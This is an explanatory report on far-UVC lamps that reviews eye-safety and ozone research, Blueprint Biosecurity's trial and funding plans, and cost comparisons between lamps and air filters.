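The eye has no layer of dead cells over the cornea to block far-UVC. Udovicic and colleagues conclude that the tear film gives very limited protection, citing a measurement in which about 80% of far-UVC could pass through it, although popular explanations often credit it with blocking the light. Far-UVC therefore reaches living cells, and safety depends on how deep it goes and how fast the eye replaces the cells it damages.

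Animal results are encouraging. In rats, a Japanese group led by Sachiko Kaidzu found corneal injury only above 5,000 mJ/cm² at 222 nm, compared with 20 mJ/cm² at 254 nm. Doses of 1,500 mJ/cm² damaged DNA only in the upper cells of the corneal rim, which contains the eye's stem cells, but 5,000 mJ/cm² also damaged the deepest cells. In a 66-week study of 48 hairless mice, daily doses of up to 400 mJ/cm² did not significantly affect vision or eye pressure.

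Studies of human tissue give more reason for caution. Zamudio Diaz and colleagues exposed donated corneas to 40 mJ/cm² at 222 nm, a quarter of ACGIH's eye limit, and found DNA damage in 60% of the surface cells. But storage had thinned the surface layer to about half its normal depth, and their simulations suggest that in a healthy eye damaging light would reach only the middle of that layer. They also gave lab-grown corneal tissue four doses of 150 mJ/cm², two hours apart. A day later, it had about twice as many damaged cells as after one dose. It is unknown whether damage would keep building up under daily exposure or whether the cornea would shed damaged cells as fast as they formed.

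Two studies have followed people in rooms lit with far-UVC. In Japan, Sugihara and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular safety of 222-nm far-ultraviolet-c full-room germicidal irradiation*, monitored doctors who worked in an eye-examination room with far-UVC lamps. They followed six doctors for the first year and only four for the full three years. The doctors kept their visual acuity, and none developed cataracts or growths on the eye. But they spent only about five or six hours a week in the room, and their estimated dose in the first year was 2.8 mJ/cm² a day, less than 2% of ACGIH's eye limit. Five of the original six also wore glasses, which block most 222 nm light. Even with higher exposure, four people would be too few to rule out a harm that affects half of everyone exposed.

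The Scottish study was larger but shorter. Kousha, O'Mahoney and colleagues (2023), in *222 nm Far-UVC from filtered Krypton-Chloride excimer lamps*, put 38 people in a simulated office under ceiling lamps and surveyed them about eye discomfort straight afterwards and several days later. The participants reported no significant discomfort. The team measured exposure at the head rather than the eyes, and the most exposed quarter of participants received 20 to 50 mJ/cm².

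The brow shades the eyes from much of the light from overhead lamps. Duncan and colleagues placed a mannequin under such lamps and found that, even in the worst position, its eyes received an average of 5.8% of the maximum skin dose. At that ratio, the most exposed Scottish participants would have received about 1 to 3 mJ/cm² at the eye. Someone who received ACGIH's skin limit of 480 mJ/cm² would receive about 28 mJ/cm² at the eye, well below the eye limit of 160. The brow would give less shade to a patient lying in bed, a baby on its back, or anyone facing a lamp aimed across the room from a corner.

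In *Interventional human ocular safety experiments for 222-nm far-ultraviolet-C lamp irradiation*, Sugihara and colleagues (2025) tested exposure without that shade by aiming the light directly at the eyes of five adults, at doses of 22 to 75 mJ/cm². Each wore glasses that blocked ultraviolet from one eye for comparison. Ophthalmologists found no clinically significant injury to the cornea the next day or over the following six months. However, participants reported watering, dryness, redness and mild pain, which began a couple of hours after the exposure started and cleared within half a day. All the doses were less than half of ACGIH's eye limit, so a person could stay within the limit and still get sore eyes.

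### Swett's claim and the German objection

Swett told McKenzie that no available evidence suggests significant short-term or long-term harm to skin or eyes. The studies above support him on injury, but his claim holds only if sore eyes don't count as significant harm, and the evidence on long-term harm is mostly from mice. He also described the long mouse study as running "every day of the week", but the mice were not exposed on weekends.

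Swett treats the question as open. Blueprint Biosecurity argues that researchers should start long-term studies now, because lamps in widespread use would shine on people with many different skin conditions. His reasoning is partly tactical, since some people will insist on waiting for years of data, and starting now would end that wait sooner.

The German commission, which advises the federal government, looked at much the same evidence in 2023 and recommended a different policy. It found the data insufficient to rule out health risks and asked for legal rules on unshielded lamps in public spaces, with protection at least as strict as ICNIRP's limits. It also raised an objection that does not depend on missing data. Under a basic principle of radiation protection, a new exposure should do more good than harm, and the commission says that enclosed ultraviolet units can disinfect air without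 exposing anyone. This objection depends on its claim that the alternatives are equivalent. Justen, in *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies*, thinks far-UVC may work better than conventional upper-room lamps because it treats all the air in a room constantly. He judges that current evidence supports its use within existing guidelines.

The commission also distrusted some of the research. The lead author of some studies had patented the principle of the filtered KrCl lamp, and the only manufacturer licensing it had supplied lamps for several studies and paid for some of them. Advocates, researchers and sellers also meet often in this small field. Blueprint Biosecurity co-sponsored the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2024 workshop, where Brenner and Eadie spoke and an executive of the lamp maker Ushio attended. These ties are a reason for independent replication,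 but they do not show that any particular result is wrong. The 2026 German review is not independent of the commission's report, because Udovicic chaired the commission's working group and her co-authors had helped with the report.

### Ozone and fine particles

Far-UVC also changes the air itself. Light with a wavelength below 242 nm can split oxygen molecules, and the loose atoms join other oxygen molecules to make ozone:

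O₂ + light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

Conventional germicidal UV at 254 nm cannot split oxygen this way. Ozone irritates the lungs and reacts with vapours such as limonene, found in scented products, to form compounds that evaporate less easily. These condense into new particles or onto existing ones, forming secondary aerosol.

How much ozone builds up depends on how fast the room removes it. Let P be the rate at which the lamps make ozone, a the air changes per hour, and k_s the rate at which carpets, walls and other surfaces destroy it. If C is the concentration in the room and C_b the concentration in the incoming air, then

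dC/dt = P + a(C_b − C) − k_s C

Setting this to zero gives the steady level, (P + aC_b)/(a + k_s). With the lamps off, P is zero, so the lamps add

added ozone = P/(a + k_s)

Much of the early alarm about ozone, around 2023, came from tests in laboratory chambers with little or no ventilation, where ozone accumulates. Measurements in real rooms were lower. Peng and colleagues found about 6.5 parts per billion (ppb) of added ozone in a small office with less than one air change per hour and an average of 2 µW/cm² of far-UVC.

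Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, then tested a carpeted, windowless conference room in New York. It had 1.3 air changes per hour, and the lounge outside served as the comparison. The team first used one commercial lamp, the number its maker recommends for a room that size. It gave an average of 0.2 µW/cm² at the height used for safety checks, with a peak of 0.9. They then used four stronger lamps, which averaged 4.1 µW/cm² and peaked at 9.0. (Brenner's slide on the experiment gives the one-lamp peak as about 1 mW/cm², which is a thousand times too high.)

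With one lamp, the team found no significant change in ozone or particles, although ozone rose by an average of 2.7 ppb relative to the lounge. Most of that rise was probably background drift, because four lamps had 14 times the output and raised ozone by only 9.5 ppb. The number of particles rose by 16% with four lamps, but this came from a single run and was not statistically significant (P = 0.11).

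The one-lamp result is reassuring only for a low dose. Based on the 2018 influenza figure, 0.2 µW/cm² provides just 1.3 eACH, though the Leeds team measured 35 eACH for a bacterium at a slightly lower average intensity. The four-lamp result is more useful for estimating how much ozone a stronger installation would add. Carpeted rooms destroy ozone at a rate of about 0.5 to 2.3 per hour, so the lamps must have made 17 to 34 ppb an hour, or 4 to 8 ppb an hour for each µW/cm². A simulation by Barber and colleagues gives about 7 ppb an hour. At that rate, a lamp providing 10 eACH against influenza would add about 3 ppb in a room like this one. If the virus is as sensitive as the 2024 measurements suggest, the same protection would add a tenth as much ozone.

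Brenner, a co-author of the New York study, told the FDA that far-UVC significantly affects air quality only when lamps exceed current dose limits in very airtight rooms. His group's particle data are consistent with that, but the claim is too strong for ozone. Far-UVC exposure in the office Peng studied averaged well under half of ACGIH's eye limit, yet ozone still rose by 6.5 ppb. For comparison, background ozone in the New York suite ranged from 2 to 20 ppb. A room held at the eye limit throughout would gain about 8 ppb of ozone even with 3 air changes per hour and surfaces removing ozone at a rate of 2 per hour. These experiments did not test whether increases of that size harm anyone.

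Atmospheric chemists worry about the pollutants that the ozone forms. In *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry*, a modelling study, far-UVC raised ozone in a simulated kitchen to 11 times its level under incandescent lighting. In simulated classrooms, it produced up to 5.3 ppb of oxidation products, mostly from the oils on people's skin, compared with 0.08 ppb for 254 nm light. The model left out secondary aerosol, so it underestimates the possible harm. Goss and Kroll found in 2025 that 222 nm light also forms particles in ways that ozone chemistry alone does not predict, so a calculation based only on ozone could miss some of the pollution.

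The researchers disagree less about practical advice than about conclusions. Goss and Kroll recommend the lowest effective dose, as do Brenner and his New York co-authors, who say better ventilation would reduce ozone further. Peng's group modeled far-UVC and 254 nm light at doses that inactivate virus equally fast. Far-UVC affected the air less than 254 nm light in rooms with moderate or good ventilation, but more in poorly ventilated ones. Classrooms are among the places where Swett most wants the lamps, and many are poorly ventilated.

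## What did Blueprint propose to fund, and how was the plan received?

Blueprint Biosecurity plans to organise, and partly pay for, the studies that lamp makers have little reason to fund, ending in a large randomised trial. Published responses were mostly favourable. The main disagreements are over whether good evidence will be enough to get lamps installed, and whether far-UVC deserves more attention than older ultraviolet lamps and air filters.

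### Why lamp makers don't pay for trials

A new drug needs clinical trials and FDA approval before it can be sold. Williamson, announcing the Blueprint in Works in Progress in March 2025, pointed out that nobody needs such approval to install a far-UVC lamp in an office, school or nightclub. This makes lamps easy to sell, but cautious buyers have no trusted body's verdict to rely on. Swett told McKenzie that people new to the field are glad to avoid the FDA until they try to persuade a large organisation, where anyone can object and there is no authority to cite.

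Swett also said that far-UVC has no regulatory body, but that claim is too broad. *Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices* (Martonicz, 2026) reports on an expert panel about how the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency divide oversight of whole-room disinfection devices, and which claims make a product a medical device. A company can also seek FDA clearance for an air disinfection product. Climate Control News' *In-duct air disinfection device* (2026) announced one such product, ViroZap, which treats air inside ducts with UVA. The announcement warns that UVC can burn skin and damage the retina, and makes no exception for far-UVC. Buyers have no official ruling on far-UVC to check that warning against.

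Williamson's other explanation is free-riding. A successful trial would raise profits across the industry, but a firm will pay for one only if the share of that gain it expects to capture is greater than the trial's cost. Swett estimates that tens of thousands of far-UVC lamps exist, priced from a hundred to a few thousand dollars. If there are 50,000 and they cost $1,000 each, all the makers together have taken in about $50 million since the technology began, which leaves little for a large trial. A patent reduces free-riding, and the licensed maker of filtered lamps did pay for some safety studies, but those were far smaller than an infection trial.

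A commenter on a forum for effective altruists described a circular problem. Health bodies don't recommend far-UVC lamps without data, so few people buy them. Manufacturers then have little reason to develop cheaper ones, and researchers can't collect the data because so few lamps are in use.

### From dose studies to a large trial

Williamson modelled the research plan on the three phases of drug testing. The first studies, corresponding to Phases I and II, would measure the doses needed in real rooms and fill gaps in knowledge about far-UVC's biological and chemical effects. Cluster-randomised trials, corresponding to Phase III, would then test whether the lamps prevent infections. Longterm Wiki's copy of Blueprint's publication page lists much the same priorities and adds the design of effective installations. Unlike drugs, which never reach the public if they fail an early phase, far-UVC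 lamps are already on sale.

Blueprint introduced its research programme, AIR, on 31 March 2025, three weeks after the preprint. The five-year programme was to include safety studies, a trial in about 50 settings and a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In November 2025 Blueprint made awards of roughly $1 million under a scheme called EXHALE. It also opened a call for trial protocols, Far-UVC for Infection Reduction (FIR).

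The call was still open on 14 January 2026, when Nnadi, an applicant, asked forum users for advice in *Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)* (2026). Nnadi planned to use nasal swabs for the main outcome. Swabs can confirm an infection, but Swett told McKenzie that trials should also measure what buyers care about. He wants school trials to count absences, because many schools' funding depends on attendance. The two aims conflict somewhat, because children miss school for many reasons that lamps can't affect, which makes any benefit harder to detect.

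Whether 50 settings are enough depends on the size of the effect. A standard formula for cluster-randomised trials gives the number of settings, c, needed in each group:

c = 1 + 7.84 × [(2 − δ)/m + v²(1 + (1 − δ)²)] / δ²

Here δ is the fraction of infections the lamps prevent, m is the number of infections expected in each untreated setting, and v measures how much infection rates vary between settings for other reasons. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 settings in each group, 50 infections per untreated setting and the common planning value of 0.25 for v, the trial could detect a reduction of about 21%. The lamps could not achieve that reduction in a care home where residents catch only 15% of their infections near them. The trial therefore needs places where people mostly mix under the lamps, or many more settings.

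As of December 2026, Blueprint does not appear to have announced sites for the large trial or published results from AIR, EXHALE or FIR.

Money may be one obstacle. Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity 990*, named after the tax return that American nonprofits file, lists 2024 revenue of about $1.8 million, expenses of about $3.1 million and ten employees. It also describes Blueprint as a subordinate of another nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Donors are harder to trace because American law lets most charities omit donors' names from the public copy of the return. The provincial grant to extend the Nova Scotia trial, in three care homes, was $1.1 million, about the same as the whole EXHALE round. A trial in 50 settings would probably need a much larger funder.

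The US government had looked like a possible partner. The Department of Health and Human Services was sponsoring a National Academies study of whether trials of far-UVC were appropriate, what safety and efficacy criteria they should meet first, and where to hold them. On 23 April 2025, about three weeks after Blueprint introduced AIR, the department told the Academies to stop all work on the study, and the committee never released a report. The Academies' project description lists only the department as sponsor and does not mention AIR, though the committee's task closely matches the study in Blueprint's plan. Cautious institutions could have cited the committee's report as an authority, although the committee was not a regulator.

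According to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026), the US federal government is spending $150 million on new technology for clean indoor air. That weakens Swett and Patel's complaint that government research programmes have no place for such defences, although funding new technology is different from testing whether existing lamps prevent infections.

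### What it would cost to protect a classroom

Swett told McKenzie that protecting a typical classroom costs a little over $1,000 a year, including the lamps, installation and electricity. For a class of 30, that is a bit more than $30 per child. He finds it "very easy to believe" that the cost could fall tenfold as production grows, though he doesn't know how low it could go.

How far costs can fall may depend on the type of lamp. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that KrCl lamps could fall only to about a third of their cost at the time. Solid-state emitters, which work more like LEDs, could in principle bring a twentyfold reduction, but the commenter expected them to take five to ten years and tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

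Some lamps already cost much less than Swett's estimate implies. Aerolamp recommends one $500 lamp per 250 square feet, so a 750-square-foot classroom needs three. Spread over five years, that $1,500 comes to $300 a year, or $10 per child in a class of 30, before installation and electricity.

Swett also said that the handful of cost-benefit analyses of far-UVC all come out positive, some with benefits tens to hundreds of times the cost. He didn't name the analyses. Huang notes that the Blueprint describes such analyses as preliminary, and they rely on assumptions about how many infections the lamps prevent, since no published trial has measured it.

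If everyday respiratory illness costs the United States $200 billion a year, in line with Swett's estimate, that averages about $590 for each of its 340 million people. Lamps that spared a child a tenth of that would save $59 a year for about $33, a benefit-cost ratio of just under two. To reach a ratio of ten at the same price, they would have to prevent more than half of the average person's burden. By this rough calculation, a positive return is plausible, but ratios in the tens or hundreds would require cheaper lamps, a large allowance for pandemics, or many fewer infections taken home by children.

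The organisation that buys the lamps also has to receive enough of the benefit. Swett's model is fire safety, where insurers charged more for dangerous buildings long before most regulations existed. He hopes a convincing trial would lead insurers to reward far-UVC in the same way. Lawsuits against owners who don't install it might follow, and eventually building rules, with governments and charities paying for those who can't afford it. McKenzie added that large companies employ people to count fire extinguishers but have no director of air quality, so nobody has the job of buying lamps. He once predicted that far-UVC would be widespread in the United States by 2030 and now thinks that was a little optimistic.

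### Praise and earlier warnings

Early readers mostly accepted Blueprint's diagnosis. In *Exploring Far-UVC*, Benzo (2025) recommended the preprint to effective altruists twelve days after its release because Benzo considered the technology promising, little known and short of real-world data. Like Williamson's announcement, the post led with the figure of 184 air changes per hour from the Leeds chamber. Benzo credited the figure to "Wood 2020", but Eadie's team published it in 2022. The figure is a poor guide to what a buyer would get, since Kaufman's model of an ordinary room gives about 12.

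Huang praised the Blueprint in June 2025 as a strong and detailed framework, but wanted it to cover hospitals more fully. Infections caught during medical care kill nearly 100,000 Americans a year. The Blueprint mentions that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, cuts payments to hospitals with poor infection records, but Huang points out that Medicare gives them no funding or guidance for buying disinfection equipment.

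Huang also blames hospitals' neglect of earlier disinfection equipment on fragmented regulation, hesitant purchasing, complicated operation and a lack of money for upkeep. If far-UVC met the same obstacles, a successful trial would not be enough to bring it into wide use. Automatic ceiling lamps avoid some of the difficulty of operation, since nobody has to clear a room and wheel in a robot. They don't solve the problems of purchasing and upkeep, so Swett's hopes for insurers matter to the plan almost as much as the trial.

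In late 2023, before the Blueprint came out, Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, published *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light and Disease Transmission Reduction*, a review for which it consulted Swett and Williamson. Founders Pledge found far-UVC promising but cautioned against "over-hyping" it, and recommended that donors promote germicidal ultraviolet without favouring one wavelength. Conventional upper-room lamps were far cheaper to produce, had been used for decades and already had some technical standards. However, they are bulky, are unsuitable for low ceilings and need technicians who may be hard to find.

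Founders Pledge worried that hasty installation could lock in an inferior technology or turn the public against all germicidal ultraviolet. It argued that a small gain in speed isn't worth that risk, because catastrophic outbreaks are rare and a backlash might be impossible to reverse. McKenzie, by contrast, argues that every week of delay causes deaths.

A simple model helps to compare the two positions. Suppose lamps are worth b in an average year, and hurrying brings them into use a year earlier but adds q to the probability that the public rejects them for N years. Hurrying gains b and loses qNb on average, so it is worthwhile only if q is less than 1/N, or about 3 percentage points for a 30-year backlash. The frequency of pandemics cancels out because it affects the gain and the loss equally, so the case for caution rests on how long a backlash would last.

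Blueprint's plan partly addresses this concern by putting safety studies before the large trial. The two organisations also agree on the main need, since the Founders Pledge review's top recommendation was to advocate for large public research programmes on how well germicidal ultraviolet reduces transmission in real buildings. They differ on whether to centre such a programme on far-UVC. Swett doesn't treat far-UVC as the only option, and told McKenzie that ventilation and portable air cleaners also bring very good returns.

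Jose-Luis Jimenez, a chemist at the University of Colorado, raised a different concern at the first international far-UVC congress in June 2023. He favoured ultraviolet in very high-risk places such as hospitals, but feared that builders, schools and shopping malls would use far-UVC as an excuse not to invest in ventilation and filters. This objection is serious because ozone from the lamps builds up most in poorly ventilated rooms, where owners would be most tempted to install them instead of improving ventilation.

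Official advice in the United States does not favour far-UVC over other methods. CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) recommends filtration and germicidal ultraviolet together for cleaning the air, which is close to the neutral position that Founders Pledge urged donors to take. The German commission's request for legal rules on unshielded lamps is much less favourable.

### Lamps or filters

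In 2026 Damon Binder argued on the site Defenses in Depth that people trying to control airborne germs should prioritize filters over far-UVC. He treated the two as close substitutes, since both add equivalent air changes, and found that "on current pricing, filtration is cheaper." Kaufman replied on his blog, jefftk, on 27 April that Binder had overestimated the price of the lamps, underestimated the noise of filters and considered only a small room.

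Binder had used a $2,500 fixture. Kaufman substituted the $500 Aerolamp, which has a moderately higher output, and kept Binder's assumptions of a 30 m² room and 11,000 hours of use over five years. Electricity adds $16.50, and the lamp averages 9.8 eACH as it dims, so each eACH costs 516.50/9.8, or about $53. This is the same cost per eACH as the cheapest filter in Binder's comparison, a commercial purifier called the AirFanta 3Pro. The other two filters in the comparison are homemade devices that combine a box fan with one or more filters.

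Kaufman then ran the filters at half speed, because the AirFanta is too loud for conversation at full speed and people unplug noisy machines. He assumed that running at half speed halves their output. The last two columns of his results also use half speed.

| Five-year cost per eACH | 30 m² room, filters at full speed | 30 m² room, filters at half speed | 240 m² room, 2.5 m ceiling | 240 m² room, 6 m ceiling |
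|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerolamp | $53 | $53 | $230 | $316 |
| AirFanta 3Pro | $53 | $106 | $848 | $2,035 |
| Box fan with MERV-13 filter | $79 | $158 | $1,264 | $3,033 |
| Corsi-Rosenthal box | $95 | $190 | $1,520 | $3,648 |

The Aerolamp's costs in the larger rooms are slightly too low, because they match the output of a new lamp, whereas the small-room figure allows for dimming. With the dimmed outputs that Kaufman gives, 1.9 and 1.4 eACH, the costs rise to about $270 and $370. His conclusion still holds at these costs. It also holds if noise is ignored, since the AirFanta at full speed would still cost about $420 per eACH in the first large room and $1,020 in the taller one.

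Binder replied on the effective altruists' forum that he had missed the Aerolamp and added it to his article. He agreed that lamps do better in larger rooms and that noise can be a problem, but thought Kaufman might have overestimated how much cleaning power filters lose at lower speeds. Kaufman cited his own test of one purifier, which lost half its output when turned down from high to medium, and a review in which the AirFanta lost 40% of its output as its noise fell from 56 to 45 decibels. At that loss, the AirFanta would cost about $88 per eACH in the small room, still more than the lamp.

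Binder's revised article also pointed out that the $500 lamp lacks the safety certification expected of a finished consumer product. Kaufman agreed that the issue had come up with potential buyers and said the makers were working on a cheaper, certified version.

The small-room result is less certain than a single price suggests, because the lamp's performance depends on the germ. Kaufman told Binder that his starting figure of 11.6 eACH was the median for 25 bacteria and viruses, with values from 0.4 to 44. With the same allowance for dimming, the lamp's cost per eACH runs from about $14 for the most sensitive germ to nearly $1,400 for the most resistant. A filter traps particles of a given size whatever germ they carry, and it also removes smoke, pollen and dust, which far-UVC does not. When a forum user asked about Nigeria, where an Aerolamp would cost about nine months' minimum wage,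 Kaufman recommended a filter because of the dust and pollution there.

For a small office, the option with the lowest cost per equivalent air change may not be the best purchase. McKenzie says in Complex Systems that an office system might deliver 1.5 air changes per hour. Reaching the CDC's target of 5 takes another 3.5, which a quiet filter may provide for less than the price of a single far-UVC lamp. Kaufman's case for far-UVC is much stronger in a dance hall or a cafeteria.

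Both men compare the cost of cleaning air, not the cost of preventing infections. AirQualityNews' *Air filters fail to reduce infections in care homes, trial finds* reports that high-efficiency filters made no difference to respiratory infections in the largest real-world trial of portable filters so far, led by the University of Bristol. Silent lamps might have done better if staff had switched off the filters because of their noise, a possibility that CIDRAP's point about proper use leaves open. But lamps in the same places would probably have failed too if residents caught their infections at close range or in rooms without a filter.
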